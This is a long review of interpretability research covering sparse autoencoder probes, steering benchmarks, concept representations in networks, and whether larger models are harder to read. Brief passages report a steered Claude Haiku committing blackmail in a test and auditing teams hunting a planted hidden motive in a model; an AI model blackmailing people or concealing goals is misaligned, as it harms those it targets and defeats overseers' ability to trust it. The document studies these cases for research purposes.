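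This was partly because the SAEs had lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test examples but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs. A score of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement, so the test could show that SAEs were worse but not that they were better. The linear probe had also benefited from the work on SAEs. Early in the project, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this difference and others like it, which the linear probe might otherwise have learned.

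Smith and colleagues also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. In that case, even a perfect SAE would need many latents to detect it. This would be a good defence of SAEs as descriptions of the model, but it wouldn't help a company that needs to detect harmful requests.

### A broader test with 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five other methods, ranging from a linear probe to a small neural network. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks included recognising front-page headlines, basketball players and grammatical sentences. They used Gemma-2-9B for the main experiments and repeated the most important ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

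They tested whether adding SAE probes to the five rival methods would improve results. For each task, they chose the method that scored best on a validation set and then measured its score on new test data. With SAE probes available, they chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. This can happen when a method scores higher on the validation set than on new data. For example, if a linear probe scores 0.90 on both sets, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation set but 0.88 on the test set, choosing the SAE probe lowers the test score from 0.90 to 0.88.

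SAE probes brought no meaningful gain when there were very few training examples or when one answer was rare, even though they should have had an advantage in difficult conditions like these. In a direct comparison with a linear probe, they also didn't help when some training labels were wrong. On eight tasks with altered inputs, such as translations, they often did worse than the linear probe.

Anthropic had earlier found that classifiers built on SAE features could compete with those built on raw activations, at least for prompts about bioweapons. Its classifiers used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, rather than its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 tasks, the SAE classifiers won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% with last-token values. To make the comparison fairer, they then let the raw-activation classifiers use the whole prompt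 too, by learning which tokens to focus on. The SAE classifiers' win rate fell to 8.7%.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* also objects that this study unfairly uses the same layer for every task. A model might represent a concept with a few latents in some other layer, and using the wrong layer would hurt a probe limited to a few latents more than an ordinary one. This objection is reasonable, and researchers could test it by repeating the study at every layer. Goodfire argues that such evaluations may underrate SAEs because they mostly use clean data that closely resembles the data the detector will be used on. This criticism applies less to Kantamneni and colleagues, who included wrong labels and translated text in their tests.

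SAEs did better at exposing faults in data. One of the best latents for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's responded mainly to punctuation, which led the researchers to discover that the AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. Another latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, and its output often differed from the labels in a standard grammar dataset. The combined votes of three language models on 1,000 of the sentences also differed from about 25% of the labels. But Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same faults with ordinary probes, so SAEs were convenient for this job but not necessary.

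### Steering compared with asking

Control is a separate test from detection. In *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), two Gemma 2 models had to follow an instruction while working in one of 500 concepts. For example, a model might have to give cooking advice that mentions baseball. A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and writing fluently ($f$), and the benchmark combined the three:

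$$s = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

A response that scores 1 for the concept and 2 on each of the other two measures gets 1.5 overall. If any of the three scores is 0, the total is 0, so a method can't do well by making the model write incoherently about the concept.

Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89 on average, while steering with SAE latents scored about 0.17. Even steering with a very simple direction, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, scored 0.24. This direction detected concepts with an AUC of 0.94, compared with about 0.70 for the SAE latents. When Wu and colleagues chose latents using labelled examples instead of automatic labels, the AUC for detection rose above 0.9, but steering didn't improve. Bad labels therefore explain most of the SAEs' poor detection but not their poor steering.

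Steering a model may require different latents from those that best detect a concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes what a latent responds to from how it affects the model's output. Latents with a clear effect on the output were much better for steering than latents that were good detectors, even when the detectors seemed relevant to the concept.

In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B with better-chosen latents. They used posts from Stack Exchange forums, which users tag by topic, and measured how well each latent's activity over a whole post predicted the tags. They kept the 50 best matches that met their other conditions and chose a steering strength for each latent, whereas the original study used one strength for all. On several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a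 small set of added weights, but prompting still did better.

Dropping one of the conditions, a clear effect on the output, made only a modest difference. That is surprising if good detectors are usually poor at steering. Matching latents to whole posts may find a different kind of detector than matching them to single words does.

The researchers kept only the best matches, so the result shows that well-chosen latents can steer a model, but not how often an SAE contains a good latent for the concept somebody needs. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for checking labels than in a product.

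### Can the benchmarks tell good SAEs from bad ones?

SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, scores over 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. SAEs that reconstructed activations more accurately didn't reliably do better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn short lists of latents nested inside longer ones, reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than the best designs but did best on five of the eight measures. Simple methods beat SAEs on several tasks.

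One task is to make a model answer that Paris is in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. A method trained specifically for this kind of change scored 0.87, and Chanin measured 0.71 for a standard SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

Chanin's main finding is that some of the measures are unreliable. Two of them test whether removing a few latents removes one concept from a classifier and leaves others alone. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. One of the two measures was also very noisy when the tests removed 50 latents. Scores from repeated runs on the same SAE with different random seeds typically differed from their average by 23%.

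Both measures were among the five on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, so part of that lead is now in doubt. Chanin also trained four similar versions of one design three times each, and on many measures a different version scored best each time. The most reliable measure was the one based on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. Many of the small improvements that researchers report for new SAE designs depend on these measures, though AxBench's large gaps between SAEs and rival methods don't.

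### Changing one concept and moving others

Steering towards one concept can also affect others. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that varied in sentiment, domain (such as news or science), voice (active or passive) and tense. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. By the usual measures, the SAEs separated these concepts well. Most latents responded to only one concept, though it generally took about ten latents to capture a concept fully.

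The researchers then turned up the latent that best matched each value, such as "positive" or "past tense", and used probes on the model's last layer to see what else changed. They defined selectivity as:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\text{change in the intended value}|}{\sum |\text{changes in the values of other concepts}|}$$

On Gemma, the average score was between 0.25 and 0.67, depending on the SAE and its training data. A score of 0.25 means that the unwanted changes add up to four times the intended one. That sum covers seven to nine other values, so each unwanted change is on average about half the size of the intended one, which is still a large side effect for someone who wanted to change only the tense.

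When Mueller and colleagues turned up two latents at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects. Someone who had measured each latent's side effects could therefore predict what a pair would do, but they couldn't have predicted those side effects from the texts that activate each latent. When they measured selectivity, the researchers set each latent to five times its highest value in the training data, so gentler steering might have fewer side effects.

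A latent's effect can also depend on the prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores for the next token changed. Few latents had one consistent effect. Latents involved in recalling which country a city is in had fairly orderly effects, though these usually varied in several ways. Latents involved in operations such as copying an earlier word had scattered effects.

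This makes sense for copying, because a latent that helps to copy "chair" in one prompt and "apple" in another will make different words more likely in each. Even if its label were completely accurate, a person would still need to know the prompt to predict what removing the latent would do.

### What a feature connects to

One way to predict a feature's effects is to look at the later features it influences. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) present early results from Anthropic on this approach in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both seemed to mean "green". The features had similar top examples, and both directly favoured words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

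To explain the difference, the researchers ranked each feature's connections by their weight and by how the two connected features activate together on real text. The feature that affected the answer connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second feature connected to features for hex codes, which programmers use to specify colours, so the researchers tested it by asking for the hex value of green. When they suppressed the second feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

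They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that steered the model. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and guessing would give about 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
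| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and favoured words | 0.446 |
| Top examples and connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

A score of 0.355 means that the right feature ranked about 2.4 on average in a group of five, compared with 3 for guessing. The improvement is modest, and ten groups is a small sample. The first row may be more important, because it suggests that top examples, the usual basis for labels, were barely better than guessing for choosing among similar features.

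Goel and colleagues also tried the method on features related to desperation. Only one of these features connected to features for acting on desperation rather than talking about it. Turning that feature up made Claude Haiku 4.5 commit blackmail in a test where it normally refuses, and none of the others had this effect. The connections therefore pointed to a feature worth monitoring. But the researchers caused the blackmail, so the result doesn't show whether Haiku would blackmail anyone without this intervention.

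### Has anyone predicted a failure from the inside?

Predicting what an unaltered model will get wrong is harder. The latent that responded to punctuation is a small success of this kind, because anyone who noticed it could have predicted that a detector trained on the same data would make mistakes on AI text that didn't end with a full stop. But those mistakes would have been the detector's, not the language model's.

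Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a model's answers would be correct on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. Suppose a model decides whether a price is between two limits by first checking each limit separately. Its answer is probably right if its activations show a clear result for both checks, but suspect if either result is unclear. On unfamiliar inputs, predictions based on the steps that cause the answer were better than those based on other information in the activations.

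This is good evidence that it is useful to find out which parts of a model cause its behaviour. But researchers must first work out how the model does the task, and they can make the prediction only once they have the input. Someone deciding whether to release a model would also want to know which kinds of input it will fail on.

Audits of planted flaws come closer to that. In the Anthropic exercise that Amodei described, four teams looked for a hidden motive in a model. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the motive. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. Access clearly helped, but the training data may have helped more than the weights, and only one team lacked access.

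A fairer comparison would give every auditor the same data and vary only their access to the model's internals. The study of natural language autoencoders did something like this. Its agents succeeded more often with the tool but still usually failed. However, the researchers had designed the flaw, and the auditors knew to look for one. Real flaws may be less distinct, and some models may have none worth reporting.

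### Predictions made in advance

A better test would use a new model and collect predictions before anyone has seen how it behaves. One team would study the model's internals. A second team would have as much time, the same information about training and a limited set of ordinary conversations with the model, but no access to its activations or weights. Each team would list the kinds of unfamiliar input it expects to make the model fail and give the list to a third party. Other researchers would then test the model on those inputs and on many that neither team had chosen.

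Suppose a model fails on 20 of 100 kinds of input, and two teams each name the 20 they expect it to fail on. Only one team has access to readings of the model's internals. A team that guessed at random would get about 4 right. If the team without access got 9 right and the team with access got 15, and results were similar for several other models, that would be strong evidence that the readings predict failures. If both teams kept getting about 9, the readings would have added nothing to what people could learn from outside the model, even if every label looked right.

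## Does a high score show that a model has the right concepts?

Two networks can give the same answers on every test and reach them in different ways, so a better score need not come from better-organised concepts. People mostly judge models by test scores, without looking inside, so they can miss this difference. If the tests cover only some of the possible inputs, the networks may answer differently on the others. Even if they agree on every possible input, they may behave differently once someone changes them or trains them on something new.

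Here are two tiny networks that take a position $x$, negative on the left of a centre line and positive on the right:

$$A(x) = w\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big), \qquad B(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

With all three weights at 1, both networks give the same output for every $x$, including 2 at $x = 2$ and at $x = -2$. Suppose we then train each network on one new example, with a target output of 6 at $x = 2$, and adjust only these weights. Training changes A's $w$ to 3, so A also outputs 6 at $x = -2$. It changes B's $w_1$ to 3, but B still outputs 2 at $x = -2$, because $w_2$ had no effect on the example. A's change at $x = -2$ helps only if the new pattern is symmetric, so the right concepts are the ones whose regularities also hold in the new cases.

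When a model fails on an unfamiliar problem, it may lack the necessary concept, or it may have the concept but not use it there. We can't tell which from the score.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared real networks that differ in this way. Some came from Picbreeder, a former website where people bred pictures. A small network produced each picture by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour. Users picked the pictures they liked from 15 at a time, and a program made variants of those pictures' networks by changing weights and sometimes adding neurons. Users had no fixed target, and one series of variants happened to produce a picture of a skull.

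The researchers rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layout in the conventional way, starting from random weights, to copy the picture, and the result looked identical. Position is the only input, so each picture shows what its network does on every possible input. The researchers could also draw each neuron's activation as a picture.

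In the evolved network, these pictures were symmetric from early on, and different neurons handled the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, they were an irregular patchwork, and the two sides matched only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should vary separately affect one another.

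They also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull, one weight opened the mouth and another made the skull wink, and most changes kept the two sides alike. In the trained copy, every weight produced meaningless distortions. An evolved apple had a weight that only swung the stem, while the trained apple mixed up the stem, body and colour. The contrast remained when the researchers changed random combinations of weights instead of single ones, so a rotation wasn't just hiding the trained network's order. Trained networks that used only ReLUs had the same kind of patchwork.

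The skulls show that identical outputs don't guarantee similar organisation. They are weaker evidence of how often training goes wrong, because the paper covers three pictures, which were judged mostly by eye. The comparison also favours the evolved networks, because Picbreeder's search worked by changing weights and keeping the results people liked. Networks whose small changes gave good pictures probably left more descendants. The copy only had to match one finished picture and was not rewarded for treating the two sides alike.

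### From pictures to language models

Kumar and colleagues offer the picture as an analogy for everything a language model does. The analogy is loose, because a language model sees most concepts in many examples, which might lead it to handle each one in a single way. Their direct evidence comes from small behavioural tests. GPT-3 added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. With three attempts each, these results are hints at most, and replacing words without spoiling the grammar may be harder than replacing numbers.

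GPT-4 correctly answers addition problems about chickens. It may have learned one way of adding that works for all objects, or a separate way of adding animals. We can't tell which from its answers alone.

Some evidence suggests that conventional training can produce tidier networks if it includes an extra reward. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. With this reward, a network learned to draw nearly the same Picbreeder butterfly, but its internal patterns were much more regular. The researchers also trained transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. These models memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the compression reward, they reached 99% accuracy on new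 problems in about a twelfth as many steps as with the usual remedy, a penalty on large weights.

We would expect this if better organisation helps with unfamiliar cases, but the extra reward might speed up learning for some other reason. Each step also takes more computation because the second network has to run and learn too. We don't yet know how the extra reward affects language models.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

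In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a network learns from a few examples of a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1.

Their method, the inductive bias probe, assumes that a learner's concepts show in how it generalises from little data. A simple case is a walker on a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and the model reads a list of its moves. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled lists, and ask it to label other lists. They repeat this for 100 sets of labels and measure two things:

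- how often lists that end at the same position get the same label;
- how often lists that end at different positions get different labels.

A model that tracks the position should do well on both measures. The second is necessary because a model that always answered 0 would score perfectly on the first.

For the planets, the researchers used quantities computed from masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine the motion under Newton's laws. After fine-tuning, the model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They also fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity:

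$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The model's predictions were poor even for our own solar system. When a program searched for a formula to fit them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same search found Newton's law all five times when it used predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses and positions, so the task was possible.

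The predictions didn't follow the true state. That finding is firmer than any claim that the model learned these formulas as laws, because the program had to return a formula and would have returned an arbitrary one if the predictions had no pattern.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of planets in five solar systems. Each system had 450 observations, and the prompt included the force for only ten of them. Most of the models' estimates of the remaining forces were poor. These models can surely state Newton's law, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. They probably had the concept but didn't recognize that it applied.

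### Kepler instead of Newton

The orbit model seems to have failed in the other way. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Neighbouring bins started training with unrelated lists of numbers, so the model had to learn which bins were close together. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to read position from these lists and got an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A model can't calculate a distance accurately without accurate positions, or the force without the distance. The model therefore probably lacked the concept of force, though it might have stored positions in a form that a linear probe can't read.

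Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on exact coordinates, with some noise added so that the models learned to cope with their own small errors. What the models learned depended on how far back they could look:

| Positions available | Probe for force ($R^2$) | Probe for shape of the orbit ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

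Under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to work out the next one. A model that sees 100 can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which is closer to how Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. The model with the longer view also made the more accurate predictions, so the higher score went with the less general concept. An ellipse is all anyone needs to predict a single planet's path, but it is much less useful for a new problem about forces. (These are probe results, so they show what is decodable, not what the models use.)

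### Correct definitions and faulty use

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and write faulty haikus. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that such exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people do. If they don't, a model can pass the exam without understanding the concept.

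The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models got 40% of the answers wrong both when they had to produce an example and when they had to edit one. They got about 27% wrong when they had to decide whether an example fitted the concept. The paper reports this last rate as 0.55 because it doubles the rate so that guessing scores 1.

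Some of the tasks, such as spotting psychological biases in Reddit posts, might be hard for people too. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but people's scores on the same questions would be more convincing.

In one of their examples, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't. It could recognise a rhyme but didn't use that ability when writing. To see how common such contradictions were, the researchers had models write examples and later judge them. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, in only 2%. Yet R1 got 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong. Its mistakes may come from concepts that differ consistently from ours, or from trouble carrying out the tasks. A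 model that was consistent on this test also wasn't always consistent on others. o3-mini contradicted itself less than 2% of the time here, but about a third of the time when it had to write, answer and grade its own questions.

### Gaps in newer models

Similar tests from 2026 still find gaps between knowing something and using it, though their size varies a lot. *DialToM* (2026) tested how well 14 models could infer people's mental states from a dialogue and how well they could forecast the dialogue from those states. The models were significantly better at inference in all 42 comparisons. On a scale where 0 means no gap and 1 is the maximum, Gemini 3 Pro's gap was between 0.24 and 0.33, and the older DeepSeek V3's was between 0.87 and 0.90. A small gap can also mean that a model is bad at both tasks. On one set of dialogues, Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 0.11 because it was close to guessing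 at both.

*What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) found a different weakness in models that process images and text. Many could use a concept when they were told it but had trouble learning one from examples. Fifteen of the 16 models applied a rule almost perfectly when told it, scoring at least 0.98. But ten of them scored only 0.46 to 0.69 when they had to work out the rule from examples, even with accurate written descriptions in place of the images.

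To tell an unused concept from a missing one, researchers can prompt the model to think without giving it the answer. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) did this with stories about what characters know. On one benchmark, a Llama model identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that depended on it. Better prompting closed part of the gap, so the model had some ability it wasn't using. On a second benchmark, the gap was at most 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model was better at answering the questions that depended on the mental state than at identifying it. None of the models named here is among the strongest of December 2026, so the gaps may be smaller now.

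### A board recovered from moves

A model can also learn more from prediction than its task seems to require. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists did not describe the board, but probes could recover the contents of each square from the model's activations. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe's output showed a different piece on one square, the model's predicted moves changed to ones legal on the altered board. The model was therefore using its representation of the board to choose moves.

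*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes can easily read the board if they are trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of using black and white. Adding one direction to the model's activations was enough to change how it represented a square. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes work even on a single-layer version of the model.

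The board can be a real concept even if the model works it out in a messy way. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating the board and then using it to find legal moves. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis that found many local rules for the updates, whereas a person would use one rule for the whole board. One of these local rules changes three particular squares after a particular move if two of those squares are occupied.

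Vafa and colleagues tried their own test on a transformer trained on Othello games. Its top choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time. But when it had to learn arbitrary labels from 100 examples, its training on games didn't help it treat different routes to the same board alike. It scored 0.703, compared with 0.708 for a transformer that started from random weights. It also tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same moves. The training helped a great deal on more natural tasks, however. The model could tell which colour had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that started from random weights. It had evidently learned a lot about the board, but it didn't rely on the board when learning the arbitrary labels.

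### Belief geometry

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly, but in most text the hidden facts are uncertain, so a good predictor has to keep track of probabilities. Researchers who study belief geometry look for the shapes that these probabilities form in a model's activations.

Suppose a text depends on two hidden switches, each on or off. A model could store a probability for each of the four combinations, which takes three numbers because the fourth follows from the rest. It could also store only the probability that each switch is on, which takes two numbers, and multiply to get the probability of a combination. If the first switch is on with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3, both are on with probability 0.24. This is exact as long as the switches are independent given the text so far. But if the switches always match and are equally likely to be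 on or off, the model would store 0.5 for each. It would then give every combination a probability of 0.25, although two of them are impossible.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes. Each token stood for the outputs of all five at once, with no indication that there were five. Storing the processes separately would take 10 dimensions, compared with 242 for storing every combination. In the trained model, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the activations, and the parts for different processes were nearly at right angles to each other.

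The researchers then replaced some tokens at random, so the separate version was no longer exact, as with the matching switches. The models still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was high, the models added more dimensions later, as further training pushed them towards better predictions. Shai and colleagues present this as a reason for optimism in reply to Kumar and colleagues.

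Both results can be right. The five processes appeared in many combinations, so a model gained by treating them separately, while the skull network was trained on only one skull. Shai and colleagues also built their data from parts that were independent or nearly so, and real text may not divide into such parts as neatly.

The evidence from more natural text is weaker so far. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable with eight states in ordinary-looking documents. A linear readout of the model's activations identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the best possible observer. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for such shapes without planting a variable. It reports only one group of latents for which both predictions and interventions supported the interpretation. It also warns that latents that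 merely divide up a subject between them can form the same shape.

### Does scale close the gap or hide it?

As models grow, they might unify their fractured concepts, keep making the same mistakes, or cover so many cases separately that the mistakes disappear from tests. GPT-4's correct sums fit the first and third possibilities. Even if large networks converge on similar representations, that wouldn't show which of the two is right, because the shared representations could still be fractured.

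"Scale" also covers several things that may have different effects. In a simplified version of the orbit problem, Liu and colleagues found that more data gave the model a better map of positions, though the gains shrank when the dataset was already large. Using more numbers to represent each token stopped helping beyond about eight. Reducing the number of bins, which is a design choice rather than a change in scale, helped most. Kumar and colleagues expect any fracture to last longest at the frontiers of knowledge, where examples are rare.

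Researchers could test models of several sizes that all add correctly, whether the objects are pencils, chickens or something that rarely appears in text. They would find the neurons each model needs to add pencils, switch those neurons off, and measure how well the model adds other objects. If the larger models have one way of adding, accuracy should fall about equally for all objects. If it falls only for pencils, the models use separate methods despite their good scores. Backup copies of the neurons could mislead the researchers, so they should also change how a model adds in one context and check whether the change carries over to others, as it did in network A.

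Kumar and colleagues suggest a cleaner version with pictures, training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight and so on. If changes to its weights began to preserve symmetry, more examples would be enough to repair the fracture. To find out whether the repair matters, researchers could train pairs of language models, one with the extra reward that Sheppard and colleagues used and one without it. They could stop both models at the same loss, then teach them the same new tasks from a few examples. If the models with tidier representations consistently learned faster and made fewer mistakes on unfamiliar cases, that would show a real difference in the models' concepts despite their equal scores.

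## Are larger networks harder to read?

Even if larger networks have tidier concepts, they also have far more parts. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family has about 37,000 neurons and the largest about 1.3 million. Whether that makes the largest one harder to read depends on what the reader wants to find out. Researchers have measured at least five different things:

- nameability: the share of single neurons, or other units, whose role someone can state;
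- units per prediction: how many units the model needs to handle one token;
- concentration: how few parts someone has to remove to break one skill;
- the remainder: how much of the model's activity a sparse autoencoder or similar tool fails to reconstruct;
- cost: the labour and computing power that the reading takes.

These can move in opposite directions. Suppose a small network needs 400 neurons for a typical prediction and people can name half of them, while a large one needs 8,000 and people can name 90%. Someone who picks a neuron at random will find the large network easier. Someone who wants to account for a whole prediction has 200 unexplained neurons in the small network and 800 in the large one. (Whether larger models also leave more out of their written reasoning is a separate question.)

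### Nine image models and a matching task

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested something close to nameability with more than 1,900 paid online workers. For each unit, a worker saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to say which of two new images activated it more. Guessing gives a score of 50%.

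The researchers chose 84 or more random units from each of nine image models, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Two models had learned from 400 million images and most of the others from about one million. With photographs as examples, workers scored about 80% on average. They scored no higher on any other model than on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron), which was the oldest and smallest. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Computer-generated images, made to activate a unit as strongly as possible, helped workers less than photographs did, and helped least on the most accurate classifiers.

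Even the 80% score overstates how well workers understood the units. In the standard version of the task, the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the collection. The researchers repeated the task on two models with slightly less extreme images, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores fell sharply, and with computer-generated examples they were close to chance. So workers could recognise the images that activated a unit most without knowing much about how it responded to others.

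Scale may have an effect that the averages don't show. In the two models trained on 400 million images, later layers were clearly easier to read than earlier ones. This pattern was much weaker in the same designs trained on fewer images. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large datasets may make late layers easier to read and early layers harder.

### One design at many sizes

The nine models differed in design as well as size. Cammarata kept the design fixed, training his modernised versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes, and found all of them broadly legible. Neurons in the larger versions were more specific. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a larger version had several for particular kinds of car.

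Nick Cammarata also tried a more extreme reduction in neurons, according to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press report on his essay. He cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All information must pass through this layer, so if networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, they should do it here. But all ten neurons were readable, and they detected a broader range of features. One neuron, for curves and rings, replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle.

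This experiment is useful in the dispute about superposition. It is weaker evidence about how readable large networks are, because a network with too little capacity can also drop concepts, and the press report gives no figure for the accuracy this network lost.

Cammarata says that giving InceptionV1 newer design features, without changing its size or training data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%. If design matters that much, comparing large and small models with different designs could easily hide an effect of size or produce a false one.

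Network design can't fully explain why 高 and Zimmermann's team disagree, because they rank the same kinds of network in opposite orders. ConvNeXt did worse than GoogLeNet in the matching task, but 高 reports that Cammarata's team could read over 99% of the neurons in a ConvNeXt's last layer.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from what each side counted as a unit. For most of the newer models, Zimmermann's team included the outputs of skip connections, which add each block's result to a running total similar to a transformer's residual stream. Even people who think neurons are readable expect superposition there. GoogLeNet has no such running total. The readers also differed, since Zimmermann's workers had 18 images and no chance to experiment, while Cammarata is an expert with better tools and a hypothesis he hopes is right.

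Someone could give Zimmermann's matching task to new workers, using neurons from Cammarata's networks. Zimmermann's team estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At that rate, testing 84 units would cost about $300 per network.

### A smaller share of more neurons

The best evidence on how many units a language model needs for each prediction comes from the group inneratom-ai. In November 2026, they extended Goodfire's finding that one model could do without most of its weaker activations. They tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the strongest neuron activations on every token and found how many it needed to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%.

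In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. By that measure the largest model is cleaner. But it has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is much higher:

$$36 \times \frac{21.5}{37.9} \approx 20$$

The count rises about 20-fold, from 14,000 neurons per token to 286,000. The other three families of ordinary (dense) models showed the same pattern of a falling share and a rising number:

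| Family | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every model family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the size of the model. Size isn't the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model needed fewer neurons than the 2-billion-parameter Granite model.

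Part of the rise may come from the test, which allows each model's loss to increase by 2.9%. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so their allowance is smaller in absolute terms. If a small model's loss is 3 and a large one's is 2, the allowed increase is 0.087 for the small model and only 0.058 for the large one. Repeating the measurement with the same absolute allowance for every model would show how much this matters.

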